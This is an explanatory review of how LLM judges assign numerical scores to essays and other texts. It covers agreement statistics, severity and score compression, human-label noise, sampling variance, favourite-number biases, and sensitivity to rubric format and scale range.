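# Fine-grained numerical scoring by LLM judges: strengths, conservatism and limits for style

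## What an LLM judge is and how its scores are checked

A large language model (LLM) is a program that has learned from a very large body of text to continue whatever text it receives. When given an essay and an instruction to score it, the model continues with a score. An LLM judge is an LLM prompted to assess a text and return a score, a preference or written comments.

Interest in LLM judges grew because human marking is slow and expensive, and older automatic measures have limited use. Measures such as BLEU and ROUGE count the words that a text shares with a reference text. *From Generation to Judgment* (Li, Jiang and colleagues, 2024), a survey of the field, notes that they do badly on open-ended tasks, where two good answers may have few words in common. Researchers have tried LLM judges on student essays, news summaries, legal answers and descriptions of computer code. The judges usually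 give a numerical score, which people use as a measurement. It therefore matters how well the scores distinguish a good text from a slightly better one, and whether a 4 from the judge means the same as a 4 from a teacher.

### What goes in and what comes out

Rangel and Davalos (2026), in *Close in Order, Off in Scale*, used a typical LLM-judge prompt to have 22 models score essays by American school students. Each model received a role ("You are an expert essay rater"), a rubric (written criteria for each score level), the essay, and an instruction to return a whole number from 1 to 6 with a one-sentence reason. The rubric reserves a 6 for "clear and consistent mastery" and a 1 for severe flaws.

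A prompt can also give the judge only the name of a quality and the ends of the scale. Kucia, Chakraborty and Wróblewska (2026) compared such prompts with full rubrics in *LLM Essay Scoring Under Holistic and Analytic Rubrics*. They also distinguish holistic scoring, where the judge gives one mark for the whole essay, from analytic scoring, where it gives separate marks for traits such as grammar or organisation.

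Li and colleagues write the general case as R = J(C₁, …, Cₙ), where the judge J takes in n candidate texts and returns a result R. In single-text scoring, often called "pointwise" in the literature, n is 1 and the judge gives the text a number. In pairwise comparison, n is 2 and the judge picks the better text.

Pairwise comparison needs no scale, which can be an advantage. *SoK* (2026), a review of legal grading, describes a GPT-5.4 grader that matched attorneys' rankings of answers more closely when it compared pairs than when it applied a rubric. But comparing two essays shows only which is better, not whether either deserves a pass. The number of possible pairs also grows quickly, reaching 499,500 for 1,000 essays. The order in which the judge sees the two texts can affect the result too, so a common precaution is to run each pair in both orders and call it a tie if the results conflict.

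Scores convert easily into preferences, because the text with the higher score is preferred. *Benchmarking LLM-as-a-Judge for Long-Form Output Evaluation* (2026) derives preferences from single-text scores this way. Equal scores produce a tie, which is one reason people want finer-grained scores.

### Why anyone wants a fine-grained number

A student's grade should not depend on who else sat the exam. *RealMath-Eval* (2026) lists rubric-based grading and educational feedback among the uses that need this kind of absolute judgment, along with reward models, which score a language model's answers during training.

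Developers also rank systems by the average score of their outputs, and competing systems may have similar averages. *BenGER* (2026), a benchmark of German legal reasoning, has a judge mark each solution against a rubric worth 100 points. Another use of judge scores is picking the best of several generated answers. A judge limited to whole numbers from 1 to 6 must give at least two of seven answers the same score, and in practice ties appear with far fewer answers.

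Judge scores matter more when they are used to train a model. Often the model produces several answers, a judge scores them, and training makes answers like the high-scoring ones more likely. If every answer gets a 4, the scores provide no basis for favoring one over another. *Am I More Pointwise or Pairwise?* (2026) attributes the growing interest in rubric-based judges to subjects where answers are otherwise hard to check. *Step-wise Rubric Rewards for LLM Reasoning* (2026) uses a judge of this kind to check a model's reasoning against each item of a rubric. On 664 items, the judge and human annotators agreed 89.3% of the time about whether the answer satisfied the item. These were yes-or-no judgments, and a score that places a whole essay on a scale is harder to check.

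### Four essays and two judges

The usual check is to compare the judge's scores with human scores for the same texts. The result depends heavily on how the scores are compared. In an invented example, human raters give four essays scores of 2, 4, 4 and 6 on a 1–6 scale. Judge Low scores every essay one point lower than the humans do, giving 1, 3, 3 and 5. Judge Middle halves each human score's distance from 4, giving 3, 4, 4 and 5.

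**Rank correlation** measures only order. Spearman's version replaces each score with its rank and computes the ordinary (Pearson) correlation between the two sets of ranks. Kendall's version takes the share of text pairs that the judge orders as people do and subtracts the share it orders the other way, with an adjustment for ties. Both run from −1 to 1. Judge Low and Judge Middle order the essays exactly as people do, so both get a perfect 1. Pearson correlation on the raw scores doesn't distinguish them either, because it measures how closely the points follow a rising straight line, whatever its slope or height, and each judge's scores follow one exactly.

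So correlation misses both faults, even though Judge Low gives no essay its human score and Judge Middle gets the best and worst essays wrong. Real judges can also correlate well with human scores without matching them. *Judge's Verdict* (Han, Titericz Junior and colleagues, 2025) tested 54 models on 1,994 answers to questions. Thirty-six correlated with the human scores at 0.80 or better, but only 27 of those agreed with individual raters about as closely as the raters agreed with one another. On Brazilian exam essays, *LLM Judges as Raters* (Sunkavalli, 2026) found twelve judges with similar correlations whose severity differed by up to 219 points on a 1,000-point scale.

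**Quadratic weighted kappa** (QWK) is the most common measure in essay scoring, according to *Agreement Between Large Language Models and Human Raters in Essay Scoring* (2025). It compares actual scores, corrects for chance and penalises large misses more heavily:

QWK = 1 − (sum of w × O) / (sum of w × E), where w = (i − j)² / (K − 1)²

Here O is the number of texts with human score i and judge score j, E is the number expected if the judge assigned the same mix of scores at random, and K is the number of levels. A two-point disagreement counts four times as much as a one-point disagreement. Perfect agreement gives 1, and agreement no better than chance gives 0.

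Judge Low misses every essay by one point, so its average squared miss is 1. Pairing its scores with the human scores at random would give an average squared miss of 5, so its QWK is 1 − 1/5 = 0.80. Judge Middle is wrong on only two essays, and its average squared miss is 0.5. But its scores vary so little that random pairing would give only 2.5, so its QWK is also 1 − 0.5/2.5 = 0.80. Both exceed the 0.70 that Rangel and Davalos cite as the requirement for operational scoring.

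The **intraclass correlation** (ICC) is, in the account of Liljequist, Elfving and Skavberg Roaldsen (2019), in *Intraclass correlation*, the variance of interest divided by the total variance. For a judge and a human reference this becomes:

ICC = variance between texts / (variance between texts + variance between raters + leftover variance)

Li, Zhao and colleagues (2026), in *Grading Scale Impact on LLM-as-a-Judge*, prefer intraclass correlation to Pearson correlation because it falls when there is a general shift in a rater's scores. Here the shift lowers it by the same amount for both judges, to 0.84 each. Intraclass correlation resembles QWK because kappa with quadratic weights can be read as an intraclass correlation, as *Analysis of the weighted kappa and its maximum with Markov moves* (2020) points out.

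A second version of the ICC, which measures consistency, leaves the variance between raters out of the total. Liljequist and colleagues advise reporting both versions when raters differ systematically, because a consistency ICC higher than the absolute-agreement ICC is a sign of bias. This gap appears for Judge Low but not for Judge Middle.

Two simpler numbers measure harshness and spread more directly. The **mean signed error** is the average of the judge's score minus the human score. It is negative for a harsh judge and positive for a lenient one. The **spread ratio** is the standard deviation of the judge's scores divided by that of the human scores, and a value below 1 means the judge uses less of the scale than the humans do. Kucia and colleagues report signed error and compare the two standard deviations.

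| Measure | Judge Low (1, 3, 3, 5) | Judge Middle (3, 4, 4, 5) |
|---|---|---|
| Rank correlation | 1.00 | 1.00 |
| Pearson correlation | 1.00 | 1.00 |
| QWK | 0.80 | 0.80 |
| ICC, absolute agreement | 0.84 | 0.84 |
| ICC, consistency | 1.00 | 0.80 |
| Mean signed error | −1.0 | 0.0 |
| Spread ratio | 1.0 | 0.5 |

The two judges' errors need different corrections. Judge Low has a mean signed error of −1, so adding one point to each of its scores makes them match the human scores exactly. Judge Middle's scores need to be spread further from 4. Its mean signed error is already zero, so moving all its scores up or down only makes the agreement worse.

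Stretching works here because none of the scores in the example had to be rounded. Judge Middle would give 4.5 to an essay that people score 5, and if the judge can return only whole numbers, it must round that up or down. The essay then ties with those that people scored 4 or those they scored 6, and stretching can't separate them afterward.

How much each fault matters depends on how the scores are used. With a pass mark of 4, people pass three of the four essays, Judge Middle passes the same three, and Judge Low passes only one. If every essay with a 6 wins a prize, neither judge awards one. Either judge would serve someone who only wants the best of the four essays, because both rank it first.

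### Two meanings of "conservative"

The word "conservative" causes confusion because people use it both for judges that score low on average and for judges that avoid extreme scores. The first tendency is called severity, which means scoring below a reference, and its opposite is leniency. The second produces score compression, where the judge's scores cover a narrower part of the scale than human scores of the same texts. Compression at the top of the scale, so that good and very good texts tie, is called a ceiling effect. Research on human examiners has long distinguished severity from central tendency (the habit of staying near the middle), and Sunkavalli lists them as separate rater effects.

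Judge Low is only severe and Judge Middle is only compressed, but a judge can be both. Rangel and Davalos found compression in all 18 of the open-weight models they tested (models whose parameters anyone can download). Some of these models gave higher average scores than people did, and others gave lower ones.

Compression can also look like severity or leniency when a sample contains mostly strong or mostly weak texts. If the weakest essay is removed from the example, Judge Middle's mean signed error becomes −0.33. If the strongest is removed instead, it becomes +0.33. The same judge would look harsh to a selective university and generous to a remedial class, so a claim that a model "marks hard" means little unless the reader knows the range of texts it scored.

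### The human scores are noisy too

All these measures use the human score as the correct answer, but it is only approximately correct. On the essay collection that Rangel and Davalos used, human raters agree at a QWK of 0.745, well below perfect agreement, which is 1.

*Rho-Perfect* (Cumlin, 2026) shows how such noise limits correlation. A perfect judge would give each text the average score from an unlimited supply of raters. Its scores would still not correlate at 1 with the average of three actual raters, because that average includes random variation from those three. The highest expected correlation for any judge is √(variance of the perfect judge's scores / variance of the observed averages). If noise makes up 36% of the observed variance, the maximum is √0.64, or 0.80.

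Cumlin applies this to a program that rates the sound quality of recorded speech. The program's ratings had a correlation with listeners' ratings of 0.87 overall and 0.39 on clips with bursts of distortion. The ceiling also fell, from 0.95 to 0.70, so the listeners account for some of the drop but not all of it. A perfect judge's spread ratio would equal the same square root, so a ratio slightly below 1 is not yet evidence of compression.

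*Has Automated Essay Scoring Reached Sufficient Accuracy?* (Uto, 2026) shows that the agreement between two human raters can be too low a ceiling for a judge's agreement with one of them. Errors by both raters lower their agreement with each other, but only one rater's errors lower the agreement between that rater and an errorless judge. If two equally noisy raters correlate at 0.64, an errorless judge could reach 0.80 with either of them.

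Many studies make a different mistake, which overstates how well the judge performs. They compare the judge's agreement with a pooled label, such as the median of several raters, to the agreement between individual raters. A pooled label is less noisy than one person's scores, so it is easier for the judge to match. *When Agreement Hides Disagreement* (He, Shan and colleagues, 2026) corrected for this by comparing each rater with the median of the others. On three software-engineering benchmarks, the best judges from the original studies fell below this human baseline. Pooling also hides how much raters disagree. Six people had rated 400 notes in which programmers describe a change to their code, and on nearly half of the notes their ratings differed by at least two points on a 0–4 scale.

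A judge's measured agreement with humans can depend more on which people rate the texts than on the noise in their ratings. In *Agreement With Humans Is Not a Property of the Judge*, Narayanan (2026) used a single judge, a version of the open-weight model Qwen2.5, to score 1,600 news summaries that three experts and five crowdworkers had rated separately. The judge's correlation, averaged over four qualities, was 0.55 with the experts and 0.04 with the crowdworkers.

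Carelessness does not explain the crowdworkers' ratings, because each crowdworker's ratings correlated at about 0.62 with the average of the other four. The experts also predicted the crowd's ratings no better than the judge did. The crowd was consistently rating something else. Its scores varied with the news article and hardly at all with the system that had written the summary. Narayanan does not claim that the experts were right. They had also seen one another's first-round scores before settling their own, which may explain part of the gap. A paper could report either 0.55 or 0.04 as this judge's "correlation with human ratings".

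## How a judgment becomes a number on a scale

### From prompt to printed score

A language model writes one token at a time. A token can be a word, part of a word, or one or more digits. At each step the model computes a value called a logit for every token in its vocabulary, and a formula turns the logits into probabilities. When an LLM judge is about to write the score, most of the probability usually falls on the numbers on the scale.

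In an invented example on a 1–5 scale, the judge gives an essay a probability of 0.10 for a 3, 0.55 for a 4 and 0.35 for a 5. The software that runs the model then picks one token. If it always picks the most probable one, it prints a 4. If it draws at random in proportion to the probabilities, it prints a 4 about 55% of the time and a 3 or a 5 otherwise. Either way, it prints one whole number and discards the rest of the distribution.

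Suppose a second essay gets probabilities of 0.35 for a 3, 0.55 for a 4 and 0.10 for a 5. Its most probable score is also 4, so the two essays tie, although the probabilities favor the first. Averaging the possible scores, each weighted by its probability, would separate them, with 4.25 for the first essay and 3.75 for the second.

A setting called temperature controls how random the draw is:

p(y) = exp(l(y) / T) / Σ exp(l(k) / T)

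Here l(y) is the logit of score y, T is the temperature, and the sum runs over all tokens. A temperature of 1 leaves the model's probabilities unchanged. At 0.5, the first essay's probabilities become 0.02, 0.70 and 0.28, so a 4 appears more often. At 0, the software takes the most probable token.

Whatever the judge writes before the score also affects it, because each token depends on all the text so far. If the prompt asks for comments first, two runs can produce different comments and then different scores. If the score comes first, the comments can't influence it. On long scales, some models write 87 as a single token, while others write an 8 and then a 7, and so settle on the eighties before the exact score.

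Earlier scores in an output affect later ones in the same way. In *Large Language Models are Inconsistent and Biased Evaluators*, Stureborg, Alikaniotis and Suhara (2024) had GPT-4 score news summaries on four qualities in a single output. Its coherence and factual consistency scores had a correlation of 0.98, compared with 0.32 for human scores of the same summaries. Moving coherence from first to last in the list lowered the agreement between GPT-3.5-Turbo's coherence scores and expert scores from 0.40 to 0.37. A separate prompt for each quality avoids this problem but costs more.

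### Running the same prompt again

An LLM judge can give the same answer a different score on a second run. In *Reference-Free Rating of LLM Responses via Latent Information*, Girrbach, Su and colleagues (2025) had 12 judges score chatbot answers to 5,000 prompts. Each judge scored every answer ten times at a temperature of 0.7. The most stable judges gave their own most frequent score 70–80% of the time, and the least stable only 40–50%.

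Haldar and Hockenmaier's *Rating Roulette* (2025) ran three open-weight judges three times each on several tasks. It measured self-agreement with Krippendorff's alpha, which corrects for chance and equals 1 when all runs agree; 0.8 is conventionally considered good. Alpha ranged from 0.33 for Llama 3.1 70B to 0.79 for Qwen3-32B when the judges answered yes or no to whether a summary matched its article, and from 0.27 to 0.56 when they chose the better of two chatbot conversations. When they scored summaries from 1 to 5, self-agreement was very low for fluency, which covers grammar and style, but two of the three judges agreed with themselves much more on coherence and factual consistency.

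People disagree too, but their disagreement is usually measured between different people. Stureborg and colleagues found that GPT-4 agreed with itself across repeated samples less (alpha of 0.59) than human experts agreed with one another (0.66).

Essay scores look steadier than yes-or-no judgments. In the audit of Brazilian exam essays, Sunkavalli found that nine of twelve judges reached a reliability of 0.80 with a single run and the other three needed two. The tasks may explain part of the difference, because a small change in the probabilities can flip a yes to a no, while an essay total out of 1,000 can shift slightly without changing the essay's rank.

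Lowering the temperature removes much of the run-to-run variation in a judge's scores. Sunkavalli compared 11 judges at temperatures of 0.7 and zero and attributed 38–100% of this variance to the higher setting, depending on the judge. Only one judge became fully repeatable at zero. Average severity changed by at most 9 points out of 1,000 for any judge.

A repeatable score can still be wrong. If a judge always scores one point too low, averaging its runs reduces random variation but doesn't correct the error. For this reason, *When Consistency Does Not Mean Reliability* (2026) reports self-consistency separately from agreement with people. It tests two small judges that scored each answer three times from 0 to 100.

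Haldar and Hockenmaier go further and argue that turning sampling off hurts accuracy, but their results on the summary-matching task offer little support for this. Accuracy without sampling was 0.2 to 0.7 percentage points below that of the average single run with sampling, which for each judge is no more than the typical variation between runs. Taking the majority verdict of three runs improved accuracy more clearly, by 1.2 to 2.5 points.

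This noise matters more when the competitors are close. For *MÖVE* (2026), a benchmark of language models for the German public sector, GPT-4o Mini scored 200 items per task ten times each. The uncertainty in the average scores was small compared with the distance between the best and worst models, but about as large as the typical gap between neighbors in the ranking. The benchmark's documentation therefore recommends reading the ranking as broad tiers.

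### Favorite numbers

The randomness in a judge's scores matters more because the draws don't scatter evenly around a sensible score. Judges produce some numbers far more often than others. Stureborg and colleagues collected 64,000 ratings of news summaries from GPT-3.5-Turbo and GPT-4 on a 1–100 scale. Most fell between 70 and 100, and the models almost never used the range from 1 to 60. Scores of 90 and 95 were much more common than neighbors such as 92, and there were further peaks at 70, 75, 80 and 85. A judge that used only the multiples of 5 from 70 to 100 would be using seven of the 100 possible scores.

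In *CBEVAL*, Shaikh, Dandekar and colleagues (2024) asked a model to grade 1,000 student essays from 1 to 100. The grades clustered heavily on multiples of 5, and the most common was 65. They report that 65 was also the most common score in their tests on other datasets.

Nothing about writing quality would make a score of 65 common and 64 rare, so the spikes must come from how the model produces numbers. But neither experiment proves that any particular essay or summary deserved a different score. Human graders also like round numbers, and Stureborg and colleagues leave open how models might have picked up the habit from human text. They also note that schools rarely use the bottom of a 100-point scale.

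LLM judges also favor certain scores on short scales. Li, Dou and colleagues (2025), in *Evaluating Scoring Bias in LLM-as-a-Judge*, found that DeepSeek-V3 gave the top score to more than half of the answers on a 1–5 scale, while a Mistral model gave a 4 more often than people did. On short scales, it is harder to tell whether a judge gives many 5s because it tends to produce the token "5" or because it considers most of the answers very good.

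### Using random numbers to measure the habit

One way to separate a judge's bias toward certain numbers from its assessment of a text is to ask for a number when there is no text to assess. In *Mitigating Scoring Bias in LLM-as-a-Judge via Random Number Generation*, Asato, Shirai and Kertkeidkachorn (2026) asked five judges for random numbers within the limits of the scoring scale. A perfect random generator would give every number the same probability, so any departure from that is a bias unrelated to the quality of a text.

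They had ChatGPT write 100 versions of the request and kept the ten that each judge's model found least surprising as text. They then read the probability of each number directly from the model and averaged over the ten prompts to get P_random(y). The correction for each number y is:

B(y) = log U(y) − log P_random(y)

U(y) is the equal share, 0.2 for each number on a five-point scale. B(y) is negative for a number the model produces too often and positive for one it produces too rarely. When the judge scores a real text, the method adds λ × B(y) to the logit of each number y. The strength λ, between 0.1 and 1, was tuned on texts with human scores.

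If a judge gives the number 5 a probability of 0.4 when asked for a random number from 1 to 5, the correction with λ at 1 halves the weight of a 5 in every later judgment. The final score is the average of the possible scores, weighted by their corrected probabilities.

The five judges preferred different numbers. Llama and Prometheus (a model trained specifically for judging) favored the highest number, Gemma favored both ends of the scale, and Qwen and Mistral tended to produce a 1. These preferences changed with the limits of the scale. They also changed when the prompt included the scoring instructions before the request for a random number, so a second version of the method includes those instructions.

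The table gives the average Spearman correlation with human scores for the five judges. The blank-input column refers to an older method, which measures a judge's preferences by having it score an empty placeholder such as "N/A".

| What the judge scored | No correction | Blank input | Random numbers, with scoring instructions |
|---|---|---|---|
| Helpfulness of chatbot answers | 0.130 | 0.156 | 0.138 |
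| Coherence of summaries | 0.344 | 0.368 | 0.380 |
| Similarity of two sentences | 0.619 | 0.681 | 0.715 |
| Relatedness of two sentences | 0.563 | 0.628 | 0.617 |

Most of the gain on sentence similarity comes from one judge, Llama, whose correlation rose from 0.07 to 0.47. The other four judges started at an average of 0.75 and gained about 0.02. On summaries the method also roughly halved the average squared error, from 2.15 to 1.02, and Llama again improved the most.

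The method barely improved scoring for helpfulness. People most often gave these answers the top score of 4, while four of the five judges mostly gave a 3. But the judges rarely produced a 3 when asked for a random number, so the correction treated 3 as underused and made it even more likely. This limits the whole approach, because a judge can evidently overuse a number for reasons unrelated to how often it picks that number at random, and the correction then shifts the scores in the wrong direction.

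The method also needs access to the token probabilities and some human-scored texts for choosing λ. When Asato and colleagues allowed λ to go up to 10, the average correlation on summaries dropped from 0.380 to 0.314, because the best value on the tuning texts did not work as well on new ones. All five judges were small, with 7 to 14 billion parameters, so the results are weak evidence of how much a large model would gain.

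### Rubric order, labels and reference answers

The numbers an LLM judge tends to give depend on the prompt, and even parts of the prompt that should be irrelevant can change a score. Li, Dou and colleagues began studying this after using a judge to evaluate a financial assistant. When they added one example of an answer worth 4 points, the scores of unrelated answers unexpectedly shifted.

The experiment used five judges and up to 2,780 answers per dataset. The standard prompt listed the rubric from 1 to 5. Other versions listed it from 5 to 1 or in random order, or replaced the numbers with letter grades or Roman numerals. The answers and the description of each level stayed the same, and the temperature was zero.

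On the largest dataset, reversing the rubric changed 24% of GPT-4o's scores and 46% of those from Qwen3-8B, a much smaller model. Using letter grades changed 18% and 31%, respectively. Most of GPT-4o's changes were small. Reversing the rubric changed its scores by an average of 0.29 points across all answers, or about 1.2 points per changed score.

Some of these changes may be noise. The experiment did not repeat the standard prompt for comparison, and Sunkavalli found that most judges vary a little even at a temperature of zero.

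Many individual scores changed, but agreement with human scores changed much less. On the same dataset, GPT-4o's Spearman correlation with human scores was 0.567 with the standard prompt and between 0.563 and 0.595 with the four variations. This suggests that the affected answers were borderline cases, where the judge gave two scores nearly equal probabilities and a small change in the prompt decided between them.

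Li, Dou and colleagues recommend trying unusual formats, such as a descending rubric or letter grades, and avoiding random order. The evidence for this advice is thin. A descending rubric raised the Mistral judge's correlation from 0.507 to 0.538 on one human-scored dataset but lowered it slightly on the other. GPT-4o's best result, 0.595, came from random order, which they advise against. It is safer to pick one format and use it for every text in a comparison.

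Reference answers, which some prompts include along with the score they deserve, have a stronger effect. Adding one worth the full 5 points changed 35–49% of scores, depending on the judge and dataset. It also generally improved agreement with people, so a high rate of changed scores is not always a bad sign. When the reference answer was worth 1 to 4 points, though, DeepSeek-V3 and both Qwen judges tended to give the same score to the answer they were judging. A full-mark reference shows the judge what to look for without biasing scores in the same way.

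### Five, ten or a hundred

The range of the scale is another part of the prompt that people often choose by habit. Li, Zhao and colleagues had 12 graduate students and six models score the same 150 items on scales of 0–5, 0–10 and 0–100. The items came in equal numbers from six benchmarks, with tasks ranging from rating the similarity of two sentences to rating the quality of summaries. The students waited about a week or more before scoring the same items on another scale, so that they would be less likely to remember their earlier scores.

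Average human and average model scores agreed most on the 0–5 scale and least on the 0–10 scale. The intraclass correlations were 0.853 for 0–5, 0.805 for 0–10 and 0.840 for 0–100. The average gap between human and model scores was 11.1%, 12.2% and 11.5% of the scale, respectively.

These differences are small, and the ranking of the scales isn't stable. The 0–100 scale was best for sentence similarity, and 0–10 was best for general chatbot answers. The chatbot result is based on 25 items, with coefficients of 0.47 to 0.57 and a standard error of roughly 0.14. In a repeat of the test with two of the models at four temperatures, 0–5 ranked first outright in five of eight cases.

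The poor result for 0–10 may also be due more to the human raters than to the LLM judges. The models agreed with one another slightly better on 0–10 than on the other scales, while the human raters agreed slightly worse. Most of the human drop came from the six men, whose intraclass correlation with one another fell from 0.904 on 0–5 to 0.836 on 0–10, while the women's stayed at about 0.93. With another dozen raters, 0–10 might well not have come last.

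Raters in this experiment could use fractions on every scale, so a judge could give 3.7 out of 5 as easily as 74 out of 100. The experiment therefore compares ranges of numbers and does not show whether a judge benefits from having more scores to choose from.

If a judge had a fixed opinion and just converted it to the requested range, its scores on the three scales would match after rescaling. They nearly did for moral choices, where the average intraclass correlation across scales was 0.958. For chatbot answers it was 0.740, and for the weakest judge, Mistral, only 0.479. Some of that disagreement probably comes from sampling, because the models ran at a temperature of 1.

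### Thirteen scales and a problem with 7.2

Kim, Kim and colleagues (2026), in *Same Judgment, Different Scores*, tested more unusual ranges. GPT-5-mini answered 2,284 questions from six benchmarks in mathematics, science, coding, chat and following instructions. It then scored its own answers on 13 scales. Some were familiar, such as 0–10 and 0–100, while others had odd limits, such as 0.74–1.48. To compare them, Kim and colleagues converted every score to a common 0–100 range:

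normalized score = 100 × (score − minimum) / (maximum − minimum)

They used the 0–5 scale as the reference. On the other twelve scales, 14.2% of scores differed from the reference by more than 10 normalized points, and 5.7% differed by more than 20. Differences of more than 10 points were less common on familiar scales, at about 10% for both 0–10 and 0–100 based on their counts, compared with 24% for 0.74–1.48.

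Tasks that call for more judgment were more sensitive. After adding two benchmarks of open-ended requests and writing, Kim and colleagues found differences above 10 points in 19.9% of scores on judgment-heavy tasks, compared with 11.8% on tasks with checkable answers. But Arena-Hard, a set of difficult chat prompts that counts as judgment-heavy, had a rate of only 9.9%. The judge had given its own Arena-Hard answers an average of 97 out of 100 on the reference scale, and scores that close to the maximum have little room to move.

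Much larger shifts appeared in a follow-up with ranges one point wide or narrower. This time the reference was the 0–100 scale.

| Range | Most common score | Its normalized value | Scores more than 10 points from the reference |
|---|---|---|---|
| 6.0–7.0 | 7.0 (78% of scores) | 100 | 16.0% |
| 6.2–7.2 | 7.0 (59%) | 80 | 81.5% |
| 3.7–4.7 | 4.6 (33%) | 90 | 59.2% |
| 1.3–2.04 | 2.04 (53%) | 100 | 12.1% |

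The first two rows show the cause of the problem. The judge most often printed 7.0 on both ranges, which is full marks on 6.0–7.0 but only 80 out of 100 after conversion on 6.2–7.2. It apparently used a convenient number near the top without adjusting it to the exact limit. On 1.3–2.04 it sometimes printed 2.0, which does little harm because 2.0 converts to about 95.

The conversion makes the problem look worse than it does in the raw scores, because it turns a difference of 0.2 into 20 points. The percentages also depend on where the cut-off falls. A score of 4.6 on the 3.7–4.7 range is exactly 10 points below full marks, and 7.0 on the 6.2–7.2 range is exactly 20 below. Few people would choose such ranges, but they reveal a habit that is harder to see on ordinary scales, where the convenient number is also the maximum.

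The language of the prompt also affected how often the judge gave the maximum score. On the 0.74–1.48 range, GPT-5-mini gave English answers the maximum 39% of the time with Japanese instructions, 34% with English, 22% with Korean and 14% with Chinese.

When the prompt told the judge to give the maximum score to a fully correct answer and the minimum to a completely incorrect one, the share of large differences on the 6.2–7.2 scale fell from 65% to 3% for mathematics problems. On Arena-Hard it fell only from 97% to 72%. "Fully correct" is much vaguer for a chat reply than for a mathematics answer. Listing the permitted scores worked less well in both cases.

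Kim and colleagues then repeated the comparison of the 0–5 and 0.74–1.48 scales with 17 judges on science and mathematics questions. Large differences affected 5% of scores from Qwen3.7-Plus, 13% from GPT-5.4 and 23% from GPT-5-mini, but 94% from Llama-3.1-70B and 99% from its smaller version. Stronger judges were usually more consistent, although Qwen3-8B did better than the larger Qwen3-32B.

When GPT-5-mini scored eight models' answers to mathematics problems and chat prompts on six scales, changing the scale still never changed the models' order. On chat prompts, the 0.74–1.48 range lowered the average score by nearly 10 points, but it lowered every model's score. The test was fairly easy because all but one pair of models adjacent in the ranking were at least five points apart on the chat prompts, and models with closer scores could still change places.

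The experiment has two weaknesses besides the judge's scoring of its own answers. It does not include repeated runs on the same scale, which would show how many scores change even when the scale does not. It also has no human scores, so it can show that scales disagree but not which one is more accurate.

### What extra points add

Scales with more points produce fewer ties. Girrbach and colleagues compared whole-number scales of 1–5 and 1–10 on pairs of answers for which GPT-4 had already picked the better one. On average, the 12 judges gave both answers the same score in 53% of pairs on the 1–5 scale and 36% on the 1–10 scale.

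Breaking a tie is useful only if the better answer gets the higher score. The finer scale raised the share of pairs in the right order from 34% to 43%, but it also raised the share in the wrong order from 13% to 21%. If each tie counts as half right, accuracy rose from 60.4% to 61.0%, so the finer scale was barely better than chance at ordering answers that had tied.

The results behind this average differed between judges. Llama 3 70B improved from 71.4% to 74.8% on the same measure, while Prometheus, which has 7 billion parameters, slipped from 50.8% to 50.0%. A judge that can hardly tell good answers from bad ones has no finer distinctions to record with the extra points. The scores were also sampled at a temperature of 0.7, and that randomness may have hidden some of the benefit.

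Stureborg and colleagues found a larger gain with GPT-4, which scored summaries at a temperature of zero. Its average Kendall correlation with expert scores was 0.339 on a 1–5 scale, 0.428 on 1–10 and 0.383 on 1–100. Allowing thirds of a point on the 1–5 scale raised the correlation to 0.413, so most of the improvement came from having about 10 to 13 possible scores. The 1–100 scale was slightly better than 1–10 for coherence and much worse for relevance.

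Li, Zhao and colleagues found that 0–10 was the weakest scale, but both results can be right. They measured whether the scores matched human scores in absolute terms, and they allowed fractions on every scale. Stureborg and colleagues measured only how the scores ordered the summaries, and they compared scales with different numbers of possible scores.

Going from five whole-number scores to about ten is therefore worthwhile when ties are a problem and the judge is capable. There is little evidence that going from ten to a hundred adds anything. The judge mostly uses a few round numbers, and the extra digits suggest a precision it doesn't have. Most of this evidence comes from models released in 2025 or earlier. Newer judges gave steadier results in Kim and colleagues' comparison, so finer scales may work better with them. Even then, the judge would still output one number and discard the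 probabilities of the others.

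## How judges order texts and why their scores bunch together

LLM judges are better at ranking texts than at matching the scores humans would give them. A judge that almost never gives top marks can still tell most weak essays from good ones.

### A thousand school essays

In November 2026, Rangel and Davalos published one of the broadest recent tests of essay scoring. They randomly sampled 1,000 essays from ASAP 2.0, a public collection of argumentative essays by American students in grades 6 to 10. Human raters had given 849 of them a 2, 3 or 4 out of 6, 79 a 1, and only 72 a 5 or 6.

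Eighteen open-weight models, with 21 billion to 1.6 trillion parameters, each scored the sample once at a temperature of zero. One, Qwen3.5-397B, returned a usable score for only 22% of the essays. Four of Anthropic's proprietary Claude models scored the first 50 essays. No model was given examples of scored essays.

The typical open-weight model ranked the essays moderately well, with a median Spearman correlation of 0.53 between model and human scores. Essay length explains only part of this agreement. After Rangel and Davalos adjusted for length, the median fell to 0.36, but the correlation stayed positive for every model.

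Agreement on the actual scores was weaker. The best open-weight model, GLM-5.2, reached a QWK of 0.604, the median was 0.481 and the lowest was 0.268, compared with 0.745 between human raters. Claude Fable 5.1 reached 0.748 on its 50 essays, but the 95% confidence interval, 0.59 to 0.85, is wide enough to include both the human figure and GLM-5.2's. Claude Opus 5.5 reached 0.734, which adds little certainty because it read the same 50 essays.

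Spending more did not reliably produce better scores. Scoring 1,000 essays cost between $0.12 and $7.20 at list prices, depending on the model's price per token and how much it wrote, including any reasoning before the score. Gemma-4-31B reached a QWK of 0.578 for $0.29, statistically tied with GLM-5.2, which cost $1.83 and has 24 times as many parameters. Newer versions weren't always better either. GLM-5.3 scored 0.499, lower than GLM-5.2, and MiniMax-M3 scored 0.388, down from its predecessor's 0.502.

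Depending on the model, scores were within one point of the human score on 82–95% of essays and exactly right on 36–49%. A program that gave every essay a 3 would be within one point on 85% and exactly right on 37%, even though its QWK would be zero. On this sample, therefore, neither percentage is much use for evaluating a judge.

### Where judges agree with people as well as people do

Judges do better when they check an answer against a known correct one. In the Judge's Verdict benchmark, which used this task, Han and colleagues had three expert annotators mark answers as wrong, partly right or right. Each model marked every answer twice, once with the answer before the reference and once after it, and the benchmark averaged the two marks.

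To see whether a model could pass for one of the annotators, Han and colleagues computed Cohen's kappa (agreement corrected for chance) for every pair of raters. They then compared the model's average kappa with the humans' own:

z = (model's average kappa with the humans − average kappa between humans) / standard deviation of kappa between humans

A model counted as human-like if its z was between −1 and 1. Of the 54 models, 23 met this condition and correlated with the average human mark at 0.80 or better. Four more had z above 1, which means they agreed with the annotators more closely than the annotators agreed with one another. A judge can do this if it makes fewer random errors than a single person.

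The four were Mixtral 8x22B, Llama 3 70B, Gemma 3 27B and the 34-billion-parameter Bagel. Their kappas ranged from 0.804 to 0.813, only slightly above the human average of 0.801. Size mattered little, since a Qwen model with 30 billion parameters and Llama 3.1 with 405 billion both counted as human-like.

The boundary of the human-like group is rough. The standard deviation in the formula comes from only three numbers, one for each pair of annotators. The benchmark counts 27 models as successful, but it would count 18 with a cut-off of 0.5 and 33 with a cut-off of 1.96. Still, it compares each model with individual annotators, which is fairer than using their pooled verdict.

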